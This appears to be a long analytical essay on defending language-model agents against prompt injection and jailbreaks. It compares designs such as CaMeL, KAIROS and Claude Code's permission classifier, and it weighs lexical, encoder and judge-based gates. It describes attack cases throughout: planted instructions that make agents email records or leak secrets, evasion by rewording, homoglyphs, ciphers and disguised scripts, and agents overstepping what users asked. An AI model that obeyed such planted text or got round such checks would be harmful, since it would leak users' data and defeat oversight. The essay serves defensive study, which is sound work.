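The strictest design is the action selector. For instance, a customer service bot might be limited to a short list of actions, such as linking to the customer's last order or to the password settings. It never reads the results of those actions, so hostile text in them can't affect it. An oddly worded request might still get the wrong link, but it can't trigger an action outside the list.

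Map-reduce suits work on many documents. To find this month's invoices, for example, the system gives each file to a separate model that can answer only whether the file is an invoice. An attacker can get a hostile file counted as an invoice, as they could by uploading a fake one, but they can't affect how the system treats the other files.

Three more patterns separate planning from reading to different degrees. In plan-then-execute, the agent fixes its list of tool calls before it sees any outside data. The dual LLM pattern is Willison's division of labour, and code-then-execute extends it to a full program, as in CaMeL. The sixth pattern, context minimisation, removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer. For example, a car dealer's chatbot could turn a customer's question into a database search and then delete the question, so a hidden demand for a large discount couldn't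 influence the quote.

These restrictions make an agent less versatile. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this because they think general-purpose agents built on current language models probably can't offer reliable safety guarantees.

### Recovering lost work

Researchers in 2026 have tried to keep CaMeL's protection while completing more tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes an agent called RANDORI, whose planner can declare that it will accept a particular piece of untrusted data, such as payment details from a file that the user named. The planner decides this before it reads anything from outside, so hostile text can't influence the decision. RANDORI completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs.

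*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) presents TACIT, which checks agent-written code for forbidden data flows and doesn't need separate planning and reading models. It blocked all but one of the AgentDojo attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL.

KAIROS, built by Hempel and colleagues, delays the permission decision. It runs the agent in a virtual machine and checks every file change and network request that leaves it, whether from a tool or from a script the agent wrote. A policy based on provenance approves most of them immediately. KAIROS holds back the doubtful ones while the agent keeps working on a private copy of the files.

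For example, a setup guide might tell a coding agent to install a small script that runs whenever somebody saves a new version of the code. Many legitimate guides include this step. If the script later tries to send out a private key, KAIROS can discard the script before it reaches the real project. A language model makes these decisions after seeing what happened next.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, 2.7% of attacks succeeded against KAIROS, and the agent completed 85.1% of tasks, slightly more than without a defence. When KAIROS refused every doubtful action, about as many attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks. Using the language model to judge doubtful actions therefore let the agent complete many more tasks without measurably weakening security, at least against these attacks.

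But this model reads untrusted text, so wording matters again. When an automated attacker rewrote its instructions over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded against KAIROS, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. The model can release only what the policy has left undecided, which limits the damage if an attacker misleads it.

### Where labels get lost

A system of several agents can lose track of provenance even if each agent is secure. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that each used CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent on Slack. One agent fetched the records, in which the researchers had planted an instruction to email the records to an outsider. A coordinating agent included the summary in its request to a third agent, which handled messaging. The third agent treated the whole request, including the planted instruction,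 as coming from its user, so it planned and sent the email as well.

The fix was to pass instructions and data separately and to keep the labels on the data. On average across five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none succeeded with the fix. These tests also ran without policies.

Labels can also disappear when a system identifies data by its text. KAIROS has no access to the agent's internals, so it compares outgoing values with those that came in. If the agent rewrites a value, KAIROS can no longer match it, so Hempel and colleagues assume that the agent doesn't deliberately rewrite values.

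Singh and Srinivasa show how such a check can fail. Their coding agent was allowed to upload status reports to an approved service, and a planted instruction told it to send a secret to the same service. A rule that checked only the destination let the secret through. They then blocked any upload that contained a complete line from the secrets file, but two attacks got past this by sending the secret value without the rest of its line. A much stricter rule, which accepted only one exact text, stopped both attacks in a small follow-up. It also rejected two harmless reports with different formatting, until they changed the rule to allow for formatting differences.

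These were small tests with a single model, but the failure is easy to understand. The check identified the secret by its wording, so changing the wording defeated it. FIDES would keep the label on a shortened secret, because the shorter version still comes from the same file.

### Judging the proposed action

Claude Code's auto mode, the permission gate described at the start, needs neither a fixed plan nor labels. It has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans since August 2026. Its classifier judges the agent's next action instead of the text the agent has read. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project go to the classifier unless one of the user's narrower permission rules covers them.

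The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the tool results, because hostile text enters through them, and the agent's own messages, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve a bad action. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address for "validation". If the agent tries to comply, the classifier receives a command that sends passwords to an outside address, which the user never requested, without the file's explanation, however innocently the attacker worded it.

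If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, a classifier without the tool results can't distinguish an ID the agent looked up from one it invented. When Anthropic gave the classifier everything, it caught fewer actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Given only the tool calls, it caught the most, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

An attacker could still try to disguise the action itself, for example by having the agent write a harmful script and run it under a harmless name. Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge the script's real effect. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, many of them disguised. It missed 17% of the 52 real cases of overstepping, probably because doing slightly more than the user asked is harder to recognise as wrong than sending secrets to a stranger.

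Anthropic later had the safety company Apollo Research attack the classifier. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the project it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. With auto mode off, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the test shows little about what the classifier adds. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7. Willison, who worries more about injection than about accidents, called the results "big claims".

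CaMeL's check always gives the same result for the same labels, while the classifier can make mistakes. But the classifier can assess actions that nobody planned or wrote a specific rule for, which makes it easier to use in open-ended work.

### When people approve everything

CaMeL's questions to the user, like Claude Code's old permission prompts, help only if the user reads them carefully. People can see so many requests that they stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue.

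In an Anthropic test, 1,053 paid testers each saw a permission request for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a real user, and Anthropic had an interest in the result. Still, the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue.

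A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks. Users do look more closely at some decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the difference may be that people reject a plan because they want a better one, not because it is dangerous. Even so, users will probably answer more carefully when requests are rare and involve choices they understand.

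This is a problem for CaMeL in particular. If its policies pause 30% of banking tasks, users will see many approval requests, nearly all of them harmless, and may get so used to approving them that they approve the attacker's address too.

Better policies would reduce the number of questions, but somebody has to write and maintain those policies. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that each tool has its own policy, so a company with hundreds of tools may end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. Strict rules can also block ordinary work. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a gateway that allowed payments only to approved recipients blocked a legitimate first payment to a new one. Task completion fell from 100% to 80% in a small test where the models already resisted every attack unaided.

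### False documents and malicious users

A label records where a text came from, but not whether it is true. If a user asks FIDES to summarise three emails, an instruction in one of them can make the second model produce an empty summary, which the system will then send to the right person. A false calendar entry can change the contents of an email to the user's boss without changing the recipient.

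False content can also influence a choice that the plan left open. Foerster and colleagues placed fake cookie notices inside advertisements. Their agent had planned to close any cookie notice it found, so it clicked the fake one. The program ran exactly as planned, but the click led to the attacker's website. They call this branch steering, and like lexical camouflage, it disguises one thing as another.

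In some tasks, the user authorises the agent to act on a document's contents. In both attacks that succeeded against RANDORI, the user asked it to make a payment according to a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. One of the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's original tests was of the same kind. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes this as a limit of all such defences, because no label can distinguish a real bill from a false one in the same file. Refusing all payments based on files would also block payment of real bills.

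These designs also generally trust the user. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages are trustworthy, and most of the patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe don't protect against hostile text in the user's prompt, which an honest user may paste from a website without noticing. A company can treat its customers' messages as untrusted and restrict what they can trigger, as the car dealer does.

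Checking a request's origin and action doesn't help when the answer itself is dangerous. If somebody asks a chatbot how to make a virus more infectious, the request comes from the user and the answer goes back to them, so a provenance check would not block it. The operator still has to judge what the request is about, or decide who may ask, as Anthropic does with verified access.

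## Word-based and meaning-based gates compared

Pipelines with provenance checks still need gates that read text. The table shows how attackers misled such gates in the cases so far. The last row covers permission by origin, for comparison.

| Case | What the gate read | Who controlled the text | Direction of the disguise | Cost to the attacker | What fixed or reduced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
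| Spam filters | The words of an email | The spammer | Added legitimate words to spam | 112–149 words without feedback, or 9–29 after over 60,000 test messages | Retraining on altered spam |
| Synonym attacks on BERT | A review or news article | The attacker | Replaced telling words with synonyms | Often hundreds of queries per text, and some of the meaning | Certified training, for listed synonyms only |
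| Model routers | A user's query | The user | Made easy queries look hard, or steered harmful ones to the weak model | One prepared text, reusable on many queries | A detector trained on known attacks |
| EchoLeak | An incoming email | An outsider | Removed every mention of AI | One email, after an unknown number of attempts | Microsoft's fix, and later a rule excluding outside email |
| Weapons text in malware | A package file | The malware's author | Added a forbidden topic | One comment | Treating a refusal as unresolved |
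| Claude Fable 5 | The conversation and everything else the model reads | The user, or the author of a file or web page | Split a task into defensive or educational requests | 74 hours of testing, with no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone | A wide safety margin and vetting of customers |
| Permission by origin | Source labels and the proposed action | The author of an email or file | Supplied false facts, since rewording had no effect | Finding a task in which the user trusts the document | Asking the user, if the user reads the question |

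Better training helped most with spam. For EchoLeak and the weapons text, the more dependable remedies limited the harm a wrong verdict could cause. The weapons text was also the easiest disguise to write, because a comment in a program can contain any text.

### How much a disguise has to change

A keyword list fails as soon as the writer finds a synonym that isn't on it. A word-weight filter takes more work to evade, because the total weight of the words has to drop below the threshold. An embedding or encoder gate (a neural classifier such as BERT) scores the text as a whole. People have trouble predicting which words will change that score, but a program with access to the scores finds them easily. Zhang and colleagues found that the added text that misleads routers often has an embedding similar to those of genuinely complex queries. To mislead a language-model judge, the writer usually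 has to give the text a second plausible meaning.

These are only tendencies, and a lexical gate can do well when an attack can't avoid certain words. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a test on 50 business documents, 30 of which contained hidden instructions in the same calm tone as the rest of the text. A detector for sudden changes of style, such as orders in capitals, caught none of them. Simple patterns and a table of word substitutions caught 22, and the whole system flagged two of the 20 harmless documents. It caught all six attempts to leak data but only one of six attempts to extract the system's own instructions. An order to send data probably has to mention sending, but there are many ways to ask for a system's settings.

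Translation defeats a keyword list more thoroughly. *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (2026) calls maintaining such lists in every language impractical, and found that language models could remove planted instructions whatever language they were in. But the models generally didn't treat planted search terms as an attack. Planting such terms is the old good word attack, and it can still work on a judge that checks for instructions.

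### Tests on the same prompts

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested lexical and neural gates on the same jailbreak prompts from nine public collections. One test used gates trained on prompts from all nine. Another used attacks from five collections kept out of training. A third altered the spelling with digits, typos and invisible characters.

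| Gate | Familiar sources, F1 | Attacks caught, unfamiliar sources | Scrambled spelling, F1 | Time per prompt | Price per million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word weights (support vector machine) | 0.964 | 27% | 0.910 | 3 ms | $0.17 |
| Word counts with decision trees (LightGBM) | 0.968 | 26% | 0.948 | 49 ms | $2.77 |
| DeBERTa, an encoder | 0.963 | 48% | 0.684 | 28 ms | $7.68 |
| Gemma-2B, a small language model | 0.974 | 67% | 0.687 | 49 ms | $13.54 |

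There is almost no reason to pay 80 times as much for Gemma on familiar attacks. The lexical gates missed nearly three quarters of unfamiliar attacks because they gave almost no weight to words absent from their training data. The neural gates did better on these attacks but were also more likely to block harmless prompts. The unfamiliar test had only 100 harmless prompts, and the reported accuracy implies that DeBERTa and Gemma each flagged about 20 of them, compared with about seven for the word-weight filter.

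On the scrambled text, the order reversed and the lexical gates did better than the neural ones. Neural gates process words in fragments, and a misspelt word breaks into fragments that were rare in their training data. The lexical gates also counted features such as digits and punctuation, which probably helped. A learned representation of meaning therefore helps with new vocabulary but can hurt when the spelling is odd.

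Encoders did much worse than judges when the attack was a plausible story. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, tested gates for the Singapore government's public chatbots. They used 770 harmless prompts from real traffic, including some that sounded like attacks, and 159 attacks that another model had refined against the chatbots. The false positive rates below are calculated from the precision reported in the paper.

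| Gate | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, an encoder | 16% | 5% | 0.04 s |
| ProtectAI, an encoder | 40% | 17% | 0.04 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, a trained judge | 74% | 2% | 0.53 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as judge | 87% | 4% | 1.52 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash as judge | 92% | 5% | 2.02 s |

The test somewhat favours the Gemini judges because they had instructions to disregard fictional, academic and code framing, which many of the attacks used. The instructions also contain something close to a keyword rule. Words such as "identify" and "protect against" count as signs of good intent, although an attacker can add them too. A request to explain how phishing works therefore counts as an attack, but a request to explain how to identify phishing emails is allowed.

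*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a larger test of 47,611 inputs, most of them attacks hidden in documents. At the default threshold, GPT-5.5 as judge missed 17% of attacks and flagged 13% of harmless inputs, while an updated version of Prompt Guard missed 93% and flagged 10%. The judge took 3.9 seconds on average, and Prompt Guard took 0.04.

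These differences hardly show when nobody is trying to mislead the gate. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) had models group ordinary texts by topic, and the best embedding model averaged 65.9, compared with 66.6 for the best language model. An operator who picks a gate by its accuracy on ordinary text could reasonably choose the cheaper kind without learning how it handles disguised wording.

Tests of a whole system can also credit the gate with refusals that came from the model behind it. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated the two sources of refusals in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. Depending on the setting, the gate accounted for none of the refusals credited to it, 41% to 45% of them, or 99%.

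### Reading and changing the rules

A keyword list is the easiest gate to audit because anyone can find the entry that matched, but long lists accumulate duplicates. *Topic Matching in the Wild* (2026) describes a matcher for speech transcripts with 3,658 key phrases, of which only 2,447 were distinct. With a word-weight filter, an operator can list the words that contributed most to the score. Embeddings don't allow this, although an operator can still read the reference texts.

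An operator can update a keyword list in minutes, without examples of attacks. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026), a test of gates on legal contracts, used five patterns that the researchers wrote from published attack phrases before scoring any documents. Updating a word-weight filter or an encoder requires new labelled examples and retraining. Anthropic narrowed Fable's biology gate this way about two months after launch.

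A judge's policy is readable and a change to it takes effect at once, but small changes in wording can have large effects. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested four versions of the instructions for a Llama model acting as judge. The share of hidden instructions it caught ranged from 11% to 93%, and its false positive rate from 1.4% to 18.9%. An operator who edits one sentence of a policy therefore has to test the whole gate again, which takes much longer than the edit.

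### Cleaning up the text first

Normalisation converts a text to a standard form before the gate reads it. It removes invisible characters and replaces lookalikes, such as a Cyrillic "а", with the letters they imitate. Much of the evidence comes from a different task, detecting machine-written text, but odd characters disrupt those detectors in the same way.

Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, includes a normalisation procedure, but it doesn't convert Cyrillic letters to the Latin letters they resemble because it treats them as different letters. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), lookalikes fooled a detector 41% of the time both before and after that procedure. Using a table of lookalikes cut this to 2%. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) combined a table of 47 pairs with the removal of invisible characters, and restored 97% of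 the texts altered with invisible characters byte for byte.

Normalisation does almost nothing to counter changes in vocabulary. In *NormDetect* (2026), a detector caught 75.5% of unedited machine-written texts, but only 4.2% of those with lookalike characters and 2.0% of those with invisible characters. Normalisation raised these rates to 56.3% and 62.0%. The detector caught 14.5% of texts with synonyms swapped in, with or without normalisation, because synonym swaps don't add unusual characters for it to fix.

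The evidence is weaker for safety classifiers. *Baszta* (2026) reports that cleaning reduced changed verdicts in a Polish classifier from 8.7% to 3.0% across six kinds of disguise, but the disguises that the cleaner reversed were the researchers' own. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) recommends cleaning text only when the gate is in use, because cleaning the training data removes examples of disguise that the classifier could learn from. It also seems wise to record when cleaning changes a message, since a message full of Cyrillic lookalikes is suspicious even if its cleaned text looks harmless. POPFile kept this evidence in its artificial words.

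A language model could also paraphrase the text before the gate classifies it. This might remove strange phrasing that an attacker had tuned to get past one gate, but a faithful paraphrase of the question about jam jars would still be about jam jars. To reveal the real subject, the paraphrasing model would have to infer it, which is the same task the judge performs.

Paraphrasing can also make a gate worse. In tests by Pinneri and Louizos, rewording often changed a guard's verdict from unsafe to safe, so one paraphrase could turn a correct block into a pass. Averaging the scores of several paraphrases doesn't necessarily help. If four versions of a harmful answer get safety scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, the average is 0.55, and a gate with a threshold of 0.5 passes it. When Pinneri and Louizos trained guards towards such averages, the guards became more consistent partly by rating more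 answers safe, and their accuracy fell. Accuracy rose in the version that used a lower target whenever a few rewordings scored much safer than the rest.

Blocking a text if the guard rates any paraphrase unsafe would be stricter. Ordinary rewording rarely made a guard call a safe answer unsafe, so this rule might add few false positives. But the guard would have to classify every paraphrase, and unfamiliar styles such as legal jargon changed verdicts more often. At least one rewording in those styles changed the verdict on 6% of the answers that Llama Guard had confidently rated safe, and on 19% for Granite Guardian.

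### Checking the answer with the question

An attacker can have the model disguise its answer too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes attackers who got a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which could mislead a gate that reads only the answer.

Anthropic's exchange classifier reads the request as well. Testers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against a pair of classifiers that read the input and output separately. That is less than half the rate, but the counts are small. At the old rate, testers would be expected to find about four in 226,000 attempts, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The time needed to find attacks is better evidence. Attacks that got answers to every target question took an average of 27 hours to find against the old system, and the only one found against the new system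 took 100 hours.

The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the older pair, which is one reason Anthropic then put a filter that uses less compute in front of it.

### A cheap filter and a costly judge

In a cascade, a cheap gate settles the easy cases and passes the rest to an expensive one. Let *c*_A be the price of the cheap check, *c*_B the price of the expensive one and *a* the share of texts that the cheap gate settles. The average price per text is *c*_A + (1 − *a*)*c*_B. This is lower than *c*_B, the price of using the expensive gate for everything, only if

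*a* > *c*_A / *c*_B

Elbakoury and colleagues give this rule for routers. They warn that a cascade can start losing money without anyone noticing if traffic changes and the cheap stage resolves less of it.

In Anthropic's first cascade, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and handled about 90% of traffic without escalating it. Together they therefore used about 43% as much compute as the second classifier alone, and the first stage accounted for over three quarters of that. Replacing the first classifier with a probe, which reuses numbers the model has already computed, removed most of this compute. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, and testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

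*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports similar savings from combining a probe for cyberattack requests with Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge. Very low or very high probe scores were final, and the roughly 8% of requests in between went to the judge. The combination made fewer weighted errors than the judge alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

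This depends on the low-compute gate assigning low confidence to its wrong decisions. If it clears a share *u* of the attacks with high confidence, the cascade misses at least that share, however good the judge is. Majhi and colleagues built a cascade of keyword patterns, LightGBM and a small neural model. On attacks from unfamiliar sources, the first two stages missed 2,307 of 3,196. Adding the neural model recovered only 397 of these, because LightGBM had cleared most of the others with high confidence. On its own, the neural model caught 97.5% of the attacks, but it also flagged about 40 of the 100 harmless prompts.

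Lan and colleagues found the same problem with encoders. The updated Prompt Guard gave the attacks it missed an average attack probability of about 1%, so they looked as safe as ordinary text. To miss no more than 1% of attacks overall, each cascade had to send over 91.8% of inputs to the judge and wrongly blocked more than 40% of harmless inputs. The judge's threshold was partly responsible, because it was set so low that the judge flagged almost everything.

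Fast lexical filters are therefore a poor choice for clearing text in a cascade when attackers can choose their vocabulary. They can still block text, but putting keyword patterns in front of LightGBM cut its F1 on familiar prompts from 0.968 to 0.909, while making it faster.

### When the gate understands less than the model

One plausible explanation for these failures is that disguise works where the gate is worse at interpreting language than the model behind it. A disguised request does harm only if the model can interpret it and the gate cannot. Gates are usually less capable because operators want them to be fast and cheap to run.

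Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a version of this claim using time-lock puzzles, which encrypt a message quickly but take a fixed amount of computation to open. An attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to open. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't open it, so it can't tell the prompt from an innocent one. The proof assumes that such puzzles exist and that innocent prompts vary enough for a puzzle to be hidden among them.

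The theorem shows that such a model can exist, but Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the one in their proof is contrived, so ordinary models may not behave this way. They also prove that when neither the model nor a filter on its answers can compute whether an answer is harmful, the filter can fail even if it runs for longer than the model.

The experiments partly support the explanation. In both head-to-head tests that included disguised attacks, judges caught more of them than encoders did. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guard models and found that simple ciphers made harmful prompts harder for them to detect.

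A more capable gate doesn't always catch more disguised requests. Kramár and colleagues had a model rewrite cyberattack requests as stories and kept those that still produced harmful answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the stronger model, missed 34%. Pro also flagged fewer harmless security questions, so it may have missed more because it was more lenient.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 42% of the stories, although a gate that reads the model's own activations should have no gap. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared such monitors with the models' own refusals at the same false alarm rate. When requests had only been reworded, the models refused 65% of them, and most monitors flagged between 30% and 62%. When the requests used persuasion, the models refused 5% and the best monitor flagged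 26%. Even if the activations contain the information, a monitor must have learned to detect it.

Other gates fail because they lack information. Anthropic's exchange classifier was the old input classifier with no special training, and it became more useful because it also received the answer. The gate that passed the EchoLeak email may have processed the wording correctly, but it also needed to account for the fact that a stranger was asking for company data.

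Disguise probably also works less well than the explanation implies, because it can confuse the model too. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% and 32% under two attacks that broke up and obscured the text. A disguise must be obscure enough to get past the gate but clear enough for the model to interpret, and a weak one may fail on either count.

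### Dual-use requests and over-triggering

The explanation doesn't cover dual-use requests, where the gate and the model can both interpret the text correctly. Kramár and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on harmless security questions, such as how attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach. Neither model could identify the user. Flash flagged 14% of these questions, compared with 0.3% of ordinary prompts. Pro flagged 7% of the security questions, but it missed 16% of plainly worded attacks, compared with 9% for Flash.

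Whoever sets the thresholds then has to decide which users' false alarms matter more. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as 25 times as bad as one on a security question. That is reasonable for a product with few security researchers among its users, but it means those researchers get most of the false alarms.

Gates over-trigger only partly because they misread requests. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a student who asks how not to "bomb" a test. A gate that flags this question has misread it, and better training can help. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports that tuning a guard cut its false positives from 85 of 238 harmless prompts to one and also reduced the number of violations it missed.

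Off-the-shelf gates can be very bad at telling real attacks from harmless prompts that contain attack-like language. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tested a detector called LLM Guard on a mix of the two. With the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, LLM Guard caught none of the attacks.

The weapons text in the malware, by contrast, contained a real request for a weapon, so a gate that fired on it had classified it correctly and applied its rule. A more accurate gate with the same rule would also fire. The remedy is to change the rule or what the scanner does after a refusal.

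### Where a word list is enough

Lexical gates work best when what they block has a fixed form. In *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026), 75 handwritten patterns for known prompt injections had a precision of 99.2%, so almost everything they flagged was an attack. But they caught only 14.1% of attacks, while a trained classifier caught about 96%. The patterns would be wholly inadequate as the only gate, but they are a very good way to stop copies of published attacks quickly.

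Filters that look only at the surface of a text can also avoid blocking honest users. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), two such filters blocked none of 100 harmless prompts. The answering model refused eight of the 100 by itself, and 26 went unanswered when a guard model was added.

The form is most reliably fixed when another machine depends on it. The bank's assistant can describe a recipient in any words, but the email arrives only if the tool call contains the exact address, so a list of permitted addresses is a strong gate. Lists of permitted tool names and payment destinations are strong for the same reason. Matching card numbers and passwords in outgoing text is a weaker gate, even though they also have a fixed form, because the recipient can reassemble them if they are broken up. Singh and Srinivasa's agent got a secret past an exact match by leaving out the rest of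 its line.
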